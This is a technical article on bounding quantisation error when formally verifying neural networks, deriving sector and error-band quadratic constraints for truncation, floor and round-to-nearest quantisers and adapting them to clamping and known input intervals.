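# Bounding quantisation error in neural network verification with sector and quadratic constraints

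## Quantised inference and the claims a certificate can make

Quantisation reduces the memory and computation a neural network needs by storing its numbers in fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point values. It is routine on phones and embedded devices. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tesla's self-driving chip, which mainly runs 8-bit networks. A quantised network can only hold values on a grid, so it rounds almost every number to a nearby grid point, and its outputs differ from those of the original network.

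Neural network verification means proving a statement about a network's outputs for every input in some region. Most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić argue in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) that such a proof gives no guarantee for the quantised version. They point to a network that meets or violates its specification depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A proof that covers the quantised network therefore needs a mathematical description of rounding.

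One such description, taken from control theory, replaces the rounding function with inequalities that it always satisfies. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas built the framework for ordinary networks in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019). Li, Drummond and Duncan used the same kind of constraint in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) to bound how far a quantised network can differ from the original.

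### One number through one layer

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, describe the scheme behind TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running networks on small hardware. Each array of weights or activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) has a scale S and a zero point Z. A stored integer k stands for the real number

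r = S(k − Z).

The scale is the step size Δ, the distance between neighbouring grid values. The zero point is the integer that represents 0. The scheme must represent 0 exactly because networks often pad array borders with zeros.

In real arithmetic, a neuron with one input, a weight of 0.737 and a bias of 0.1 returns 0.737 × 1.234 + 0.1 ≈ 1.0095 when its input is 1.234. For the integer version, suppose (the numbers are invented) that weights have scale 0.01 and zero point 128, inputs have scale 0.02 and outputs scale 0.05, both with zero point 0.

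1. The weight becomes round(73.7) + 128 = 202, which stands for 0.74. The input becomes round(61.7) = 62, which stands for 1.24.
2. The hardware subtracts the zero point and multiplies: (202 − 128) × 62 = 4588. This goes into a 32-bit accumulator, where a neuron with many inputs would add up all its products.
3. The bias joins the accumulator as a 32-bit integer with scale 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. A bias of 0.1 is then exactly 500, and the total of 5088 stands for 1.0176.
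4. The output grid is coarser, so the hardware rescales the total by M = 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.004 and gets 20.352. Since M is not an integer, the program stores it as a fixed-point number and a bit shift, here 0.512 × 2⁻⁷.
5. Rounding to nearest gives 20, which stands for 1.00.
6. Clamping forces the result into the range 0 to 255. The value 20 is already inside.

If the total had been 80,000, rescaling would have given 320, the clamp would have reduced that to 255, and the output would have been 12.75 instead of 16. A total of −1000 would have given an output of 0. When the zero point is 0, the lower clamp therefore has the same effect as the ReLU, the common activation function max(0, a). Jacob and colleagues observe that trained networks tend to use the whole range from 0 to 255, so a separate activation step has no effect.

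Here q(x) is the real value that the quantiser outputs when it receives x, and e = q(x) − x is the rounding error. Rounding the weight added 0.0037 to the neuron's output, rounding the input added 0.0044, and rounding the output subtracted 0.0176, so the quantised neuron's output is 0.0095 too low. The errors partly cancelled by chance, and a proof cannot assume that they will.

Much of the verification literature uses a special case with a zero point of 0 and a scale of 2⁻ᶠ, where f is the number of fractional bits. In the QVIP paper's example, a signed 4-bit format with two fractional bits stores 1.2345 as the integer 5, which represents 1.25.

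### Rounded constants and rounded data

Quantisation changes the weight from 0.737 to 0.74 once, before verification begins. A verifier that compares the two networks uses 0.737 in the equations for the original and 0.74 in the equations for the quantised version. The discrepancy is exactly 0.003 times the input, so it is linear. As Li and colleagues note, changes to weights and biases enter the optimisation problem through the matrices that describe the networks and need no extra constraint.

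The input's rounding error, by contrast, changes with the input. It is +0.006 at 1.234, +0.002 at 1.238, and −0.006 at 1.226. A proof must cover the whole region at once, so the error e is an unknown, and the verifier needs a description of the values e can take. The same is true of the rounding error in every hidden-layer activation, since each activation changes with the input.

The term "quantised" can mislead, because people also use it for networks in which only the weights are integers. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) analyses a toy network with two inputs and 4-bit weights. Over a small input region, the largest output error is 0.044 if only the weights are quantised and 0.067 if the activations are too. An error bound of 0.05 would therefore hold with floating-point activations but fail with integer ones.

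Li and colleagues model the rounding of weights, biases and input data, but their numerical results do not include the rounding of activations. They say the framework can handle it if the quantised activation functions satisfy the right quadratic constraints. That seems correct, but their results do not cover an integer-only layer of the kind described above.

### Why replace a function that is known exactly?

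The rounding function is a staircase whose steps are all known exactly, but their number makes verification difficult. A real-valued ReLU has two straight pieces, so ten neurons give 2¹⁰ = 1024 combinations of pieces. An 8-bit activation has up to 256 levels, so ten of them give up to 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations. Exact solvers avoid visiting most of these, but Henzinger and colleagues still judge that the many flat pieces make linear-programming techniques, which work well on real-valued ReLU networks, extremely inefficient.

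Researchers disagree about whether quantisation also makes the problem harder in principle. Verifying a real-valued ReLU network against linear inequalities is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard (probably harder still) when the property can refer to individual bits, and they attributed the extra difficulty to the quantised networks. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute it to the richer specification language instead.

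Their theorems suggest that neither factor alone is enough to make the problem PSPACE-hard. With linear properties, the problem remains NP-complete after quantisation. With bit-level properties, it is still NP-complete if the network is already in its integer format. It becomes PSPACE-hard only when the properties are bit-level and the bit width is a separate parameter written in binary, so that a short number can specify an enormous width. Verifying a linear property of an 8-bit network is therefore in the same complexity class as before quantisation, but involves far more cases. Inequalities avoid the case split by covering all the quantisation levels at once, but they lose exactness.

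### Three claims

An error bound compares two networks. In the definition of Zhang and colleagues, a quantised network has error bound ε over a region if, at every grid point in the region, each of its outputs differs from the original network's by less than ε, once both are on the same scale. Their toy region contains nine grid points, with the first coordinate between 8 and 10 and the second between 5 and 7. The largest difference is 0.067, so any larger ε is a valid bound. Li and colleagues use squared distance and let the bound grow with the inputs:

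‖f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂)‖² ≤ γ + γ₁‖x₁‖² + γ₂‖x₂‖² + γₓ‖x₁ − x₂‖².

Here f₁ is the original network, f₂ is the quantised one, and x₂ is the rounded version of x₁. The solver minimises the non-negative γ coefficients.

An output range is a set that contains the quantised network's output for every input in the region, for example an interval around the command that a neural controller sends to a motor. It does not involve the original network.

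The remaining claim is that every input within some radius of a chosen point gets the same class as that point. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest, so the claim holds exactly when the margin (the score of the class predicted at the chosen point minus the highest score of any other class) stays above zero within that radius. A method's certified radius is the largest radius for which it can prove this.

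None of these claims can replace another. Suppose a verifier bounds the predicted class's score between 0.4 and 0.7 and its rival's between 0.3 and 0.5. The ranges overlap, yet the predicted class may still score higher on every input because the two scores rise and fall together. Bounding the margin between the scores directly would settle whether it does.

An error bound can show that the class is unchanged only when combined with the original network's margin. If every score changes by less than ε, the margin changes by less than 2ε, so an original margin of at least 2ε throughout the region guarantees the same class after quantisation. For ε = 0.067, a margin of 0.134 is enough. This argument fails for the classification tasks of Zhang and colleagues, because they bound the error of only the predicted class's score, and another class's score could rise by more than ε.

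Comparing a network with its quantised version at one input does not show how the two compare at neighbouring inputs. In the QVIP paper's toy network, for example, the input (0.616, 0.114) gets scores of 0.499 and 0.640 from the original and 0.500 and 0.625 from the quantised version. The class is the same and the margin shrinks from 0.141 to 0.125, but this holds only for that input. A robustness proof for the original does not carry over to the quantised version either, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that quantisation can make a robust network non-robust and a non-robust one robust. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, likewise treat error bounds and robustness as different problems.

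### Proving a claim with quadratic constraints

All of these claims have the form "for every input in the region, this inequality holds". To prove one without checking every input, a verifier can use a relaxation, which is a larger and simpler set that contains every behaviour of the network. If the claim holds across the larger set, it holds for the network. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim. It can still fail to certify a true one, because the larger set may contain behaviours that violate the claim but that the network never produces, so a failed proof is not a counterexample. The fast first stage of QEBVerif, for instance, returns either "Proved" or "Unknown".

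The ReLU shows how to build a relaxation out of inequalities. Let a be the value that enters the function and y = max(0, a) the value that leaves it. Then

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ a,  y(y − a) = 0.

The equation leaves two options, y = 0 or y = a. The condition y ≥ a rules out zero when a is positive, and y ≥ 0 rules out a when a is negative, so the three conditions together describe the ReLU exactly. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls them positivity, positive complement and complementarity.

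Each condition is a quadratic constraint, an inequality (or equation) of degree at most two that every input-output pair of the function satisfies. Fazlyab and colleagues write such constraints as vᵀQv ≥ 0, where v = (a, y, 1) and Q is a symmetric matrix. The 1 in v allows this form to express linear conditions such as y ≥ 0. Vahedi Noori and colleagues omit the 1 and show that no collection of their constraints can distinguish the ReLU from its mirror image min(0, a), because a purely quadratic expression takes the same value at (a, y) and (−a, −y).

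A constraint can also be looser than the function it describes. Weakening the equation to y(y − a) ≤ 0 allows y to lie anywhere between 0 and a. This is called a sector bound because it confines the graph to the sector between the lines y = 0 and y = a. The ReLU satisfies it, and so does y = a/2.

The S-procedure turns constraints into proofs. It derives one quadratic inequality from others by adding them up with non-negative weights, the multipliers. Suppose that a lies between −1 and 1, so that 1 − a² ≥ 0, and that the goal is y ≤ 1. The answer is obvious here, but the mechanism is the same for a large network. Expanding the right-hand side confirms that

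1 − y = ½(1 − a²) − y(y − a) + ½(a − y)² + ½(1 − y)².

The first term is non-negative because of the input range, the second is zero for a ReLU, and squares are never negative. Hence 1 − y ≥ 0. The multipliers are ½ for the input constraint and 1 for the sector bound. The conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a have multiplier 0 because the proof does not use them.

Nobody could find the multipliers by hand for a network with hundreds of neurons. But the two squares in the example add up to vᵀMv, with v = (a, y, 1) as before and

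M = [ ½ −½ 0 ; −½ 1 −½ ; 0 −½ ½ ],

where semicolons separate the rows. The eigenvalues of M are 0, ½ and 3/2. A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue always gives a quadratic expression that is never negative, so the search for a proof becomes a search for multipliers that keep the eigenvalues of M at zero or above. The entries of M depend linearly on the multipliers, which makes this a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

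Fazlyab and colleagues put the values of all neurons in all layers into one vector v and prove in general that if the matrix condition has a solution, the property holds for every input in the region. (They write the condition with the opposite sign, so their matrix must have no positive eigenvalue.) But a property can be true even when no choice of multipliers proves it.

The proof of y ≤ 1 used only the inequality y(y − a) ≤ 0, not the equation, so it also holds for y = a/2 and every other function in the sector. This is useful for quantisation because a quantised ReLU is a staircase that stays close to the ReLU's two straight lines without following them exactly, and inequalities can express how close it stays.

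## Deriving the inequalities for each rounding rule

A uniform quantiser rounds each input to an integer multiple of its step size Δ, and the rounding rule determines which inequalities a proof may use. Below, ⌊z⌋ is the largest integer that does not exceed z, and sgn(x) is the sign of x.

Truncation rounds towards zero:

q(x) = sgn(x) · Δ⌊|x|/Δ⌋.

The C language does this when it converts a floating-point number to an integer. Floor rounds downwards:

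q(x) = Δ⌊x/Δ⌋.

A processor does this when it shifts a signed integer to the right and drops the low bits. Round to nearest is floor with half a step added first:

q(x) = Δ⌊x/Δ + ½⌋.

This formula rounds up any input exactly halfway between two grid values. Other versions round such inputs to the even neighbour or away from zero, but the inequalities below hold for every version.

Truncation and floor give the same result except on negative inputs that are not grid values, where floor is one step lower. With Δ = 1/4, truncation rounds −0.05 to 0 and floor rounds it to −0.25, and this difference is enough to invalidate a proof.

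### One-sided bounds and error bands

Every number z satisfies z − 1 < ⌊z⌋ ≤ z. Setting z = x/Δ and multiplying by Δ gives the bounds for floor, x − Δ < q(x) ≤ x. Setting z = x/Δ + ½ gives x − Δ/2 < q(x) ≤ x + Δ/2 for round to nearest. Truncation matches floor for positive x and is symmetric about the origin, so negative x satisfies x ≤ q(x) < x + Δ. If the sign of x is unknown, the verifier can only use x − Δ < q(x) < x + Δ.

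Subtracting x from each part gives the error band, the two-sided limit on e = q(x) − x. The table uses ≤ throughout because semidefinite programmes work with non-strict inequalities. Its last column lists the sector bounds, proved in the next subsection.

| Rule | One-sided bounds | Error band | Sector through the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | x − Δ ≤ q ≤ x + Δ | −Δ ≤ e ≤ Δ | Slopes 0 to 1: q(x − q) ≥ 0 |
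| Floor | x − Δ ≤ q ≤ x | −Δ ≤ e ≤ 0 | No finite upper slope, only qx ≥ 0 |
| Round to nearest | x − Δ/2 ≤ q ≤ x + Δ/2 | −Δ/2 ≤ e ≤ Δ/2 | Slopes 0 to 2: q(2x − q) ≥ 0 |

Floor and truncation errors are always smaller than Δ in magnitude, but the band for truncation is twice as wide because it does not depend on the sign of x. Truncation errors are negative or zero for positive inputs and positive or zero for negative inputs, so the band has to cover both ranges.

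### Sectors

Truncation satisfies q(x − q) ≥ 0. If x ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ q ≤ x, so neither factor is negative. If x < 0, then x ≤ q ≤ 0, so neither factor is positive. The product is therefore never negative, and the graph lies between the lines q = 0 and q = x.

Round to nearest can overshoot. It sends 0.20 to 0.25, so its graph leaves the sector with slopes 0 to 1. Substituting q = x + e into the wider sector gives

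q(2x − q) = (x + e)(x − e) = x² − e².

The sector bound with slopes 0 and 2 is equivalent to the rounding error being no larger in magnitude than the input. This always holds, because 0 is a grid value at distance |x| from the input and the nearest grid value cannot be further away. No smaller upper slope works, since inputs just above 0.125 round to 0.25, which is almost twice as far from zero.

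Floor has no finite upper slope, because a tiny negative input −η goes to −Δ and the ratio Δ/η grows without limit as η shrinks. This leaves only qx ≥ 0, which means that the output never has the opposite sign to the input. The same problem arises in digital filter design. Kauraniemi, in *Analysis of Limit Cycles in the Direct Form Delta Operator Structure*, notes that stability criteria based on a sector condition do not apply to "two's complement truncation". That operation is floor, despite its name, so readers who see "truncation" in a paper or data sheet need to check what happens to negative numbers.

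One formula covers all three rules. Call an input at which the output jumps a threshold, and let d be the distance from the sector's centre to the nearest one. The centre is the point through which both lines of the sector pass, here the origin. Then

upper slope = Δ/d.

Truncation has its nearest thresholds at ±Δ, so the slope is 1. Round to nearest has them at ±Δ/2, so the slope is 2. Floor has a threshold at 0, so d = 0 and no finite slope exists.

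To see why the nearest threshold decides the matter, move outwards from the centre. The output changes by Δ at distance d and then by another Δ at every further distance Δ. After k jumps the ratio of output to input is at most

kΔ / (d + (k − 1)Δ).

Because d ≤ Δ, this ratio is largest at k = 1, where it equals Δ/d. On the other side of the centre, the first threshold is at least as far away, so the ratio is no larger there.

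The formula also suggests a repair for floor, which is to move the centre. The point (Δ/2, 0) lies on floor's graph, midway between thresholds at 0 and Δ, so a sector around it has upper slope 2:

q(2x − Δ − q) ≥ 0.

Floor is round to nearest applied to x − Δ/2, so a verifier can subtract Δ/2 from the input and then treat the rounding as round to nearest. The subtraction is linear and does not loosen the bounds.

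Here are the sector expressions at Δ = 1/4. A negative entry means that the rule violates the sector at that input.

| x | Truncation: q | Truncation: q(x − q) | Floor: q | Floor: q(x − q) | Nearest: q | Nearest: q(x − q) | Nearest: q(2x − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.1000 | 0.50 | 0.1000 | 0.75 | −0.0375 | 0.4875 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.0500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
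| −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.0125 | −0.25 | −0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| −0.70 | −0.50 | 0.1000 | −0.75 | −0.0375 | −0.75 | −0.0375 | 0.4875 |

Floor passes the test for truncation at both positive inputs but fails it at all three negative ones. A check on positive data alone, such as pixel values or ReLU outputs, would not reveal these failures. The shifted sector does hold for floor. At x = −0.05, for example, the expression equals −0.25 × (−0.10 − 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.025.

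### Multiplying the one-sided bounds

For truncation, the one-sided bounds say that Δ + e and Δ − e are both non-negative. So is their product:

(Δ + e)(Δ − e) = Δ² − e² ≥ 0.

Writing the error band as a quadratic constraint gives Δ²/4 − e² ≥ 0 for round to nearest and −e(e + Δ) ≥ 0 for floor.

It might seem prudent to give the semidefinite programme the linear bounds as well as their product. They add nothing, because

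Δ − e = [(Δ² − e²) + (Δ − e)²] / (2Δ),

and the same identity with the sign of e reversed gives Δ + e. Suppose a proof uses the bound Δ − e ≥ 0 with multiplier λ. Replacing it with the product at multiplier λ/(2Δ) leaves behind a square with a positive weight. The programme already accepts any sum of squares. Every proof that uses the linear bounds therefore has an equivalent that does not, and the verifier can drop two multipliers for each quantised number. For floor the matching identity is −e = [−e(e + Δ) + e²]/Δ.

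If e₁ and e₂ are the truncation errors of two different numbers, multiplying their bounds gives (Δ + e₁)(Δ − e₂) ≥ 0, which the separate bands do not imply in a semidefinite programme. The S-procedure derives inequalities only by adding weighted constraints and squares, so they must also hold on average over any set of points at which the constraints hold on average. Both bands hold on average over the error pairs (0.2Δ, 1.4Δ) and (−1.4Δ, −0.2Δ), because the average of e² is Δ² for each number, but the product is −0.48Δ² at both points. Including such cross products can therefore tighten a result, although their number grows with the square of the number of quantised values.

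### What the sector adds to the band

For truncation, rewriting the sector in terms of the error gives e(x + e) ≤ 0, which places e between −x and 0. Adding the band gives

- −Δ ≤ e ≤ 0 when x ≥ Δ,
- 0 ≤ e ≤ Δ when x ≤ −Δ,
- e between −x and 0 when |x| < Δ.

Together, the sector and band inequalities confine the output to a strip that has width Δ away from zero, half the width of the band. Within one step of zero, the strip narrows to a point at x = 0. Both inequalities are needed, because the sector alone allows any output from 0 to 10 at x = 10, and the band alone allows errors up to Δ at x = 0, where the true error is zero.

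The sector constraint helps much less with round to nearest. The sector gives |e| ≤ |x| and the band gives |e| ≤ Δ/2, so the sector tightens the bound only when |x| < Δ/2. If a neuron's input stays well away from zero over the whole region, a verifier can leave out the sector constraint for that neuron.

The strip is the set of points that satisfy both inequalities, and a semidefinite programme does not always recover that set exactly. Take truncation with Δ = 1/4 and an input range of 1 ≤ x ≤ 2. The true error is never positive. The best upper bound that the sector, the band and the quadratic range constraint (x − 1)(2 − x) ≥ 0 can prove is e ≤ 1/24, through the identity

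1/24 − e = ⅔[−e(x + e)] + ⅙(x − 1)(2 − x) + ⅙(2e + x − 3/2)².

The averaging test confirms that no other multipliers do better. The points (x, e) ≈ (1.910, −0.205) and (0.924, 0.288) satisfy all three constraints on average, up to rounding, and their average error is 1/24. This is still far better than the 1/4 given by the band alone. But when the input range determines the sign of x, it is simplest to use the one-sided bound for that sign. For x ≥ 0, truncation is floor, and −e(e + Δ) ≥ 0 gives the strip directly.

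### The same pair in control theory

Control engineers dealt with quantisation long before anyone verified neural networks, because digital controllers round both their measurements and their commands. Fu and Xie (2005), in *The Sector Bound Approach to Quantized Feedback Control*, trace the subject back to Rudolf Kalman, who pointed out in 1956 that quantising a stabilising controller with finitely many levels could produce sustained oscillations and chaotic behaviour. They describe bounding the quantisation error with a sector as a simple classical approach. This bound allows engineers to use existing theory for systems with an uncertain component.

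Their own contribution was to prove that this approach is not conservative in several stabilisation problems when the levels are logarithmic, meaning spaced in constant ratios. The error is then at most a fixed fraction of the input. They set uniform quantisers aside as unsuitable for their goal of stabilising a system with the coarsest possible quantiser. However small its step, a uniform quantiser rounds sufficiently small inputs to zero, which makes the error as large as the input. Far from zero, a sector through the origin greatly overestimates the error, so a uniform quantiser also needs an absolute bound on the error.

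Ferrante, Gouaisbaut and Tarbouriech (2015), in *Stabilization of continuous-time linear systems subject to input quantization*, supplied that combination. They treated the quantisation error as a discontinuous disturbance and designed controllers with linear matrix inequalities, the kind of constraint that appears in a semidefinite programme. Alsamadi, Ferrante and Tarbouriech (2022), in *Anti-windup-like Compensator Synthesis for Discrete-Time Quantized Control Systems*, credit the 2015 paper with two inequalities for truncation. For a vector of inputs x with errors e and step sizes Δ, they are

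eᵀS₁e − ΔᵀS₁Δ ≤ 0,  eᵀS₂(e + x) ≤ 0,

where S₁ and S₂ are diagonal matrices with positive entries. Those entries are the multipliers, one per coordinate and inequality. For a single number with multiplier 1, the inequalities become e² ≤ Δ² and e(e + x) ≤ 0. The expression e + x is the output q, so e(e + x) ≤ 0 is the same as q(x − q) ≥ 0.

Li and colleagues include this pair in Lemma 7, which supplies the constraints for quantised inputs in their error bound. The lemma lists the sector constraint q(x − q) ≥ 0, the linear bounds x − Δ ≤ q ≤ x + Δ, and products of those bounds. When both bounds in a product apply to the same number, the product is Δ² − e² ≥ 0, which makes the linear bounds redundant.

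The lemma also allows one factor to come from the original network's input x₁ and the other from the quantised network's input x₂. But x₂ = q(x₁) is already on the grid, so quantising it again produces no error. The mixed products therefore reduce to Δ(Δ + e) ≥ 0 and Δ(Δ − e) ≥ 0, which are the linear bounds again. Products of different coordinates would add information, but the lemma uses diagonal multipliers, which pair each coordinate only with itself. For a quantised input, the lemma therefore gives exactly the sector and the band from 2015. Li and colleagues do not cite the 2015 paper. For quantisation in control, they cite a 2010 article by Zhou, Duan and Lam.

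*On Sensor Quantization in Linear Control Systems* (Ferrante, Gouaisbaut and Tarbouriech, 2020) proves that the sector and the band still hold when the quantiser may take any value between the two sides of a jump. Allowing these values is the standard way to define solutions of a differential equation whose right-hand side jumps, which the paper needed. For a fixed x, each inequality confines e to an interval, so if the values on both sides of the jump satisfy it, all values between them do too. A proof based on these inequalities therefore does not depend on which of these values the quantiser outputs at a threshold. However, the inequalities cannot exclude the intermediate values, although no real quantiser outputs them.

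Alsamadi and colleagues prove that their stability conditions always have a solution if the system is stable without quantisation. Their proof sets every sector multiplier to zero, so the band inequality alone is enough to show that such a system settles into some bounded region around the origin. Adding the sector inequality can then shrink that region.

### Three slips in the printed version

Anyone who implements the method from the paper by Li and colleagues has to correct three details, each of which affects a proof differently.

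Equation 7 defines the quantiser, for a number of fractional bits FB, as

q(s) = sgn(s)⌊|s| · Δ⌋ / Δ, with Δ = 2⁻ᶠᴮ.

The step Δ appears to be in the wrong place in the formula. With two fractional bits Δ is 1/4, so the formula divides the input by 4, rounds it towards zero and multiplies by 4. Every input strictly between −4 and 4 becomes 0, including an input of 1, for which Lemma 7 requires an output of at least 0.75. The inequalities are therefore false for the printed function, and a certificate built from them would prove nothing about it. Alsamadi and colleagues write the same quantiser correctly, dividing by Δ inside the floor and multiplying by Δ outside it.

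A reader could also repair the formula by setting Δ = 2ᶠᴮ, and Li and colleagues list values of Δ from 2 to 32 for one of their experiments. Equation 7 then becomes correct, but the bounds in Lemma 7 become x ± 4 instead of x ± 1/4. These bounds hold but are 16 times too wide, so the certificate would be sound but almost useless. The mistake probably did not affect the experiments, because Li and colleagues report steps in the error curves for inputs between −1 and 1, and the printed formula would turn every input in that range into 0.

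The next problem is the rounding rule. Even after correction, Equation 7 describes truncation, but the text says that the paper uses floor and defines it as rounding down to a multiple of Δ. The linear bounds and their product still hold for floor, though they are looser than necessary. The sector does not. To see the damage, consider the identity

x² − q² = 2q(x − q) + (x − q)².

The sector q(x − q) ≥ 0 implies that |q| ≤ |x|. This bound holds for truncation but not for floor, which rounds −0.05 to −0.25 when Δ = 0.25. If the sector were used for floor, a solver would still find the multipliers without numerical difficulty and return a valid proof from a false premise. This error is more dangerous than a misplaced Δ because the results look plausible and hold for positive inputs. Round to nearest also violates the sector, so adapting the method to that rule, as suggested in the paper, requires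 changing the upper slope to 2 as well as changing the width of the band.

The last slip is in a table of function properties, which marks quantisation as slope-restricted. The definition, which comes from Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, requires the derivative to stay within fixed limits. The corresponding table in that earlier paper covers only activation functions and has no column for quantisation. The mistake is understandable, because a staircase has derivative 0 everywhere except at its thresholds, where it has none. But the quadratic constraint that goes with the property compares two inputs:

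(β(x − x′) − (q − q′))(q − q′ − β₀(x − x′)) ≥ 0.

Here q and q′ are the outputs for x and x′, β is the largest permitted slope and β₀ is the smallest. A limit on the derivative implies this constraint only if the function has no jumps. With Δ = 1/4, truncation sends 0.24 to 0 and 0.26 to 0.25, which gives a slope of 12.5 between the two points. Moving the inputs closer to the threshold makes the slope arbitrarily large, so no finite β works. With β = 1 and β₀ = 0, the constraint would imply that quantisation never increases the distance between two inputs, and a robustness certificate could then ignore the jumps. Lemma 7 does not include the constraint, so the mistake does not affect the paper's error bound, but it would affect an implementer who took the constraints from the table.

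### Pairs of quantised values

A slope restriction is attractive because it relates two values to each other, for example the same neuron's value at a reference input and at a perturbed one. Quantisers do satisfy some pairwise inequalities, provided both values use the same rule and the same step. The most useful is monotonicity:

(q(x) − q(x′))(x − x′) ≥ 0.

A larger input never gets a smaller output, because ⌊·⌋ never decreases. The error bands alone do not imply this. For round to nearest with Δ = 1/4, they would allow 0.24 to become 0.36 and 0.26 to become 0.14, which reverses their order.

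There is also a limit on how far rounding can push two values apart. For round to nearest,

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ |x − x′| + Δ,

because each of the two errors is at most Δ/2. The extra Δ is unavoidable, however close the inputs are. The inputs 0.124 and 0.126 differ by 0.002 and go to 0 and 0.25. Floor and truncation satisfy the same limit, but truncation can also bring values closer together by almost 2Δ. It sends both 0.24 and −0.24 to 0.

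For a semidefinite programme the natural quadratic form of this limit is (e − e′)² ≤ Δ², where e′ is the error at x′. It turns out to be redundant for round to nearest, because

Δ² − (e − e′)² = 2(Δ²/4 − e²) + 2(Δ²/4 − e′²) + (e + e′)².

The right-hand side contains only the two separate bands and a square. The same identity holds for floor once Δ/2 is added to both errors. Monotonicity is therefore the only one of the two pairwise inequalities worth a multiplier under these rules.

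### Rounding as random noise

Engineers also often model rounding error as random noise. In the usual model for round to nearest, e is equally likely to take any value between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, independently of the input and of every other error, so it has mean 0 and variance Δ²/12. The model is convenient for choosing a bit width because independent errors tend to cancel. If a neuron adds 100 rounded inputs with weight 1 and Δ = 1/4, the total error has a standard deviation of Δ√(100/12), or about 0.72, under the model. The error band allows a total error as large as 100 × Δ/2 = 12.5.

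The worst case can occur in practice because rounding is deterministic, so equal inputs have equal errors. If all 100 inputs are 0.12, as they could be in an evenly coloured part of an image, every one rounds to 0 and the total error is −12. Under the noise model, this is a deviation of more than 16 standard deviations, which should essentially never happen. The noise model describes an average over many inputs, but a certificate has to cover each input in the region, including one that an adversary chose. Using e² ≤ Δ²/12 as a quadratic constraint would make a proof unsound, since an input of 0.12 violates it.

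Rounding errors can fail to cancel in working digital filters. Kauraniemi searched exhaustively for outputs that a filter with rounding sustains after its input goes to zero. In the traditional structure, the two sections of his example filter could settle at constant outputs of 12 and 32 times the smallest step. Each rounding error was at most half a step, but the errors repeated instead of averaging out.

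Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero, so this part of the noise model holds by design. At Δ = 1/4, an input of 0.05 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8. The output in any one run can still be either neighbour, so a worst-case proof has to use the band −Δ ≤ e ≤ Δ, or equivalently Δ² − e² ≥ 0. The sector for truncation fails, and no finite upper slope can replace it, because an arbitrarily small positive input may become Δ. Monotonicity also fails, since 0.10 may go up while 0.15 goes down. A certificate built from the band holds for every possible sequence of random choices. Tighter limits that use the probabilities are possible, but they only show that the property holds in most runs.

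## Adapting the inequalities to clamping, activations and number formats

The inequalities derived so far assume a fixed step and an unlimited range. Hardware formats have a largest value, and in newer formats the step also varies with the size of a number or with the data around it. Most of the inequalities still hold with small changes, but a verifier without those changes can certify false claims.

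### Clamping

A signed 4-bit format with two fractional bits stores the integers −8 to 7, which represent −2 to 1.75. Designers can leave the most negative integer unused to make the range symmetric, from −C to C, with C = 1.75 here. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) permits this for 8-bit integers.

Clamping moves an output towards zero and never past it, so the sector bound still holds. If the unclamped output lies between 0 and 2x, the clamped output does too. The error band, however, no longer holds. With Δ = 1/4 and rounding to nearest, an input of 3 becomes 1.75, and the error of −1.25 is ten times the band's limit.

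In exchange, the verifier gains a limit on the output:

(C − q)(C + q) ≥ 0.

This limit does not connect q to x, so something has to replace the band inside the range. Two products do so:

(q + C)(x + Δ/2 − q) ≥ 0,  (C − q)(q − x + Δ/2) ≥ 0.

For the first product, either q = −C and the product is zero, or q > −C. If q > −C, the lower clamp has not changed the output and the upper clamp can only have reduced it, so q ≤ x + Δ/2 still holds. The other product follows by symmetry. Together with the output limit, the two products keep q within Δ/2 of the clamped input. For truncation, Δ replaces Δ/2. For an asymmetric range from L to U, L replaces −C and U replaces C.

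Li and colleagues leave saturation out of their error bound. They call it an important issue but suggest that temporary registers with enough bits could avoid it. Such registers stop a sum from overflowing, but the integer scheme described earlier clamps the result after the sum, when it converts it back to 8 bits, so saturation can still occur. The omission matters little in their experiments, where it is enough to check that the parameters and inputs lie within the range. With quantised activations, a verifier needs either the products above or a proof that no activation reaches the clamp.

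### Known input intervals

Such a proof requires an interval for the input of every quantiser. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) uses intervals to tighten the sectors of activation functions. For example, tanh lies between the lines of slope 0 and 1, but for inputs between −1 and 1 the lower slope rises to tanh(1), or about 0.76. For a uniform quantiser, the lower slope of a sector at the origin has to stay at 0, because the output is 0 for all sufficiently small inputs.

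Its output limits do tighten. By monotonicity, if l ≤ x ≤ u, then q(l) ≤ q(x) ≤ q(u), or as a quadratic constraint

(q(u) − q)(q − q(l)) ≥ 0.

For Δ = 1/4 and an input between 0.30 and 0.60, rounding to nearest gives an output between 0.25 and 0.50. The error band alone gives the wider range of 0.175 to 0.725. If the input lies between 0.40 and 0.60, both ends round to 0.50, so the verifier can replace the quantiser with that constant. Debbas and colleagues single out the same case when they bound rounding and clamping with zonotopes, a kind of polytope.

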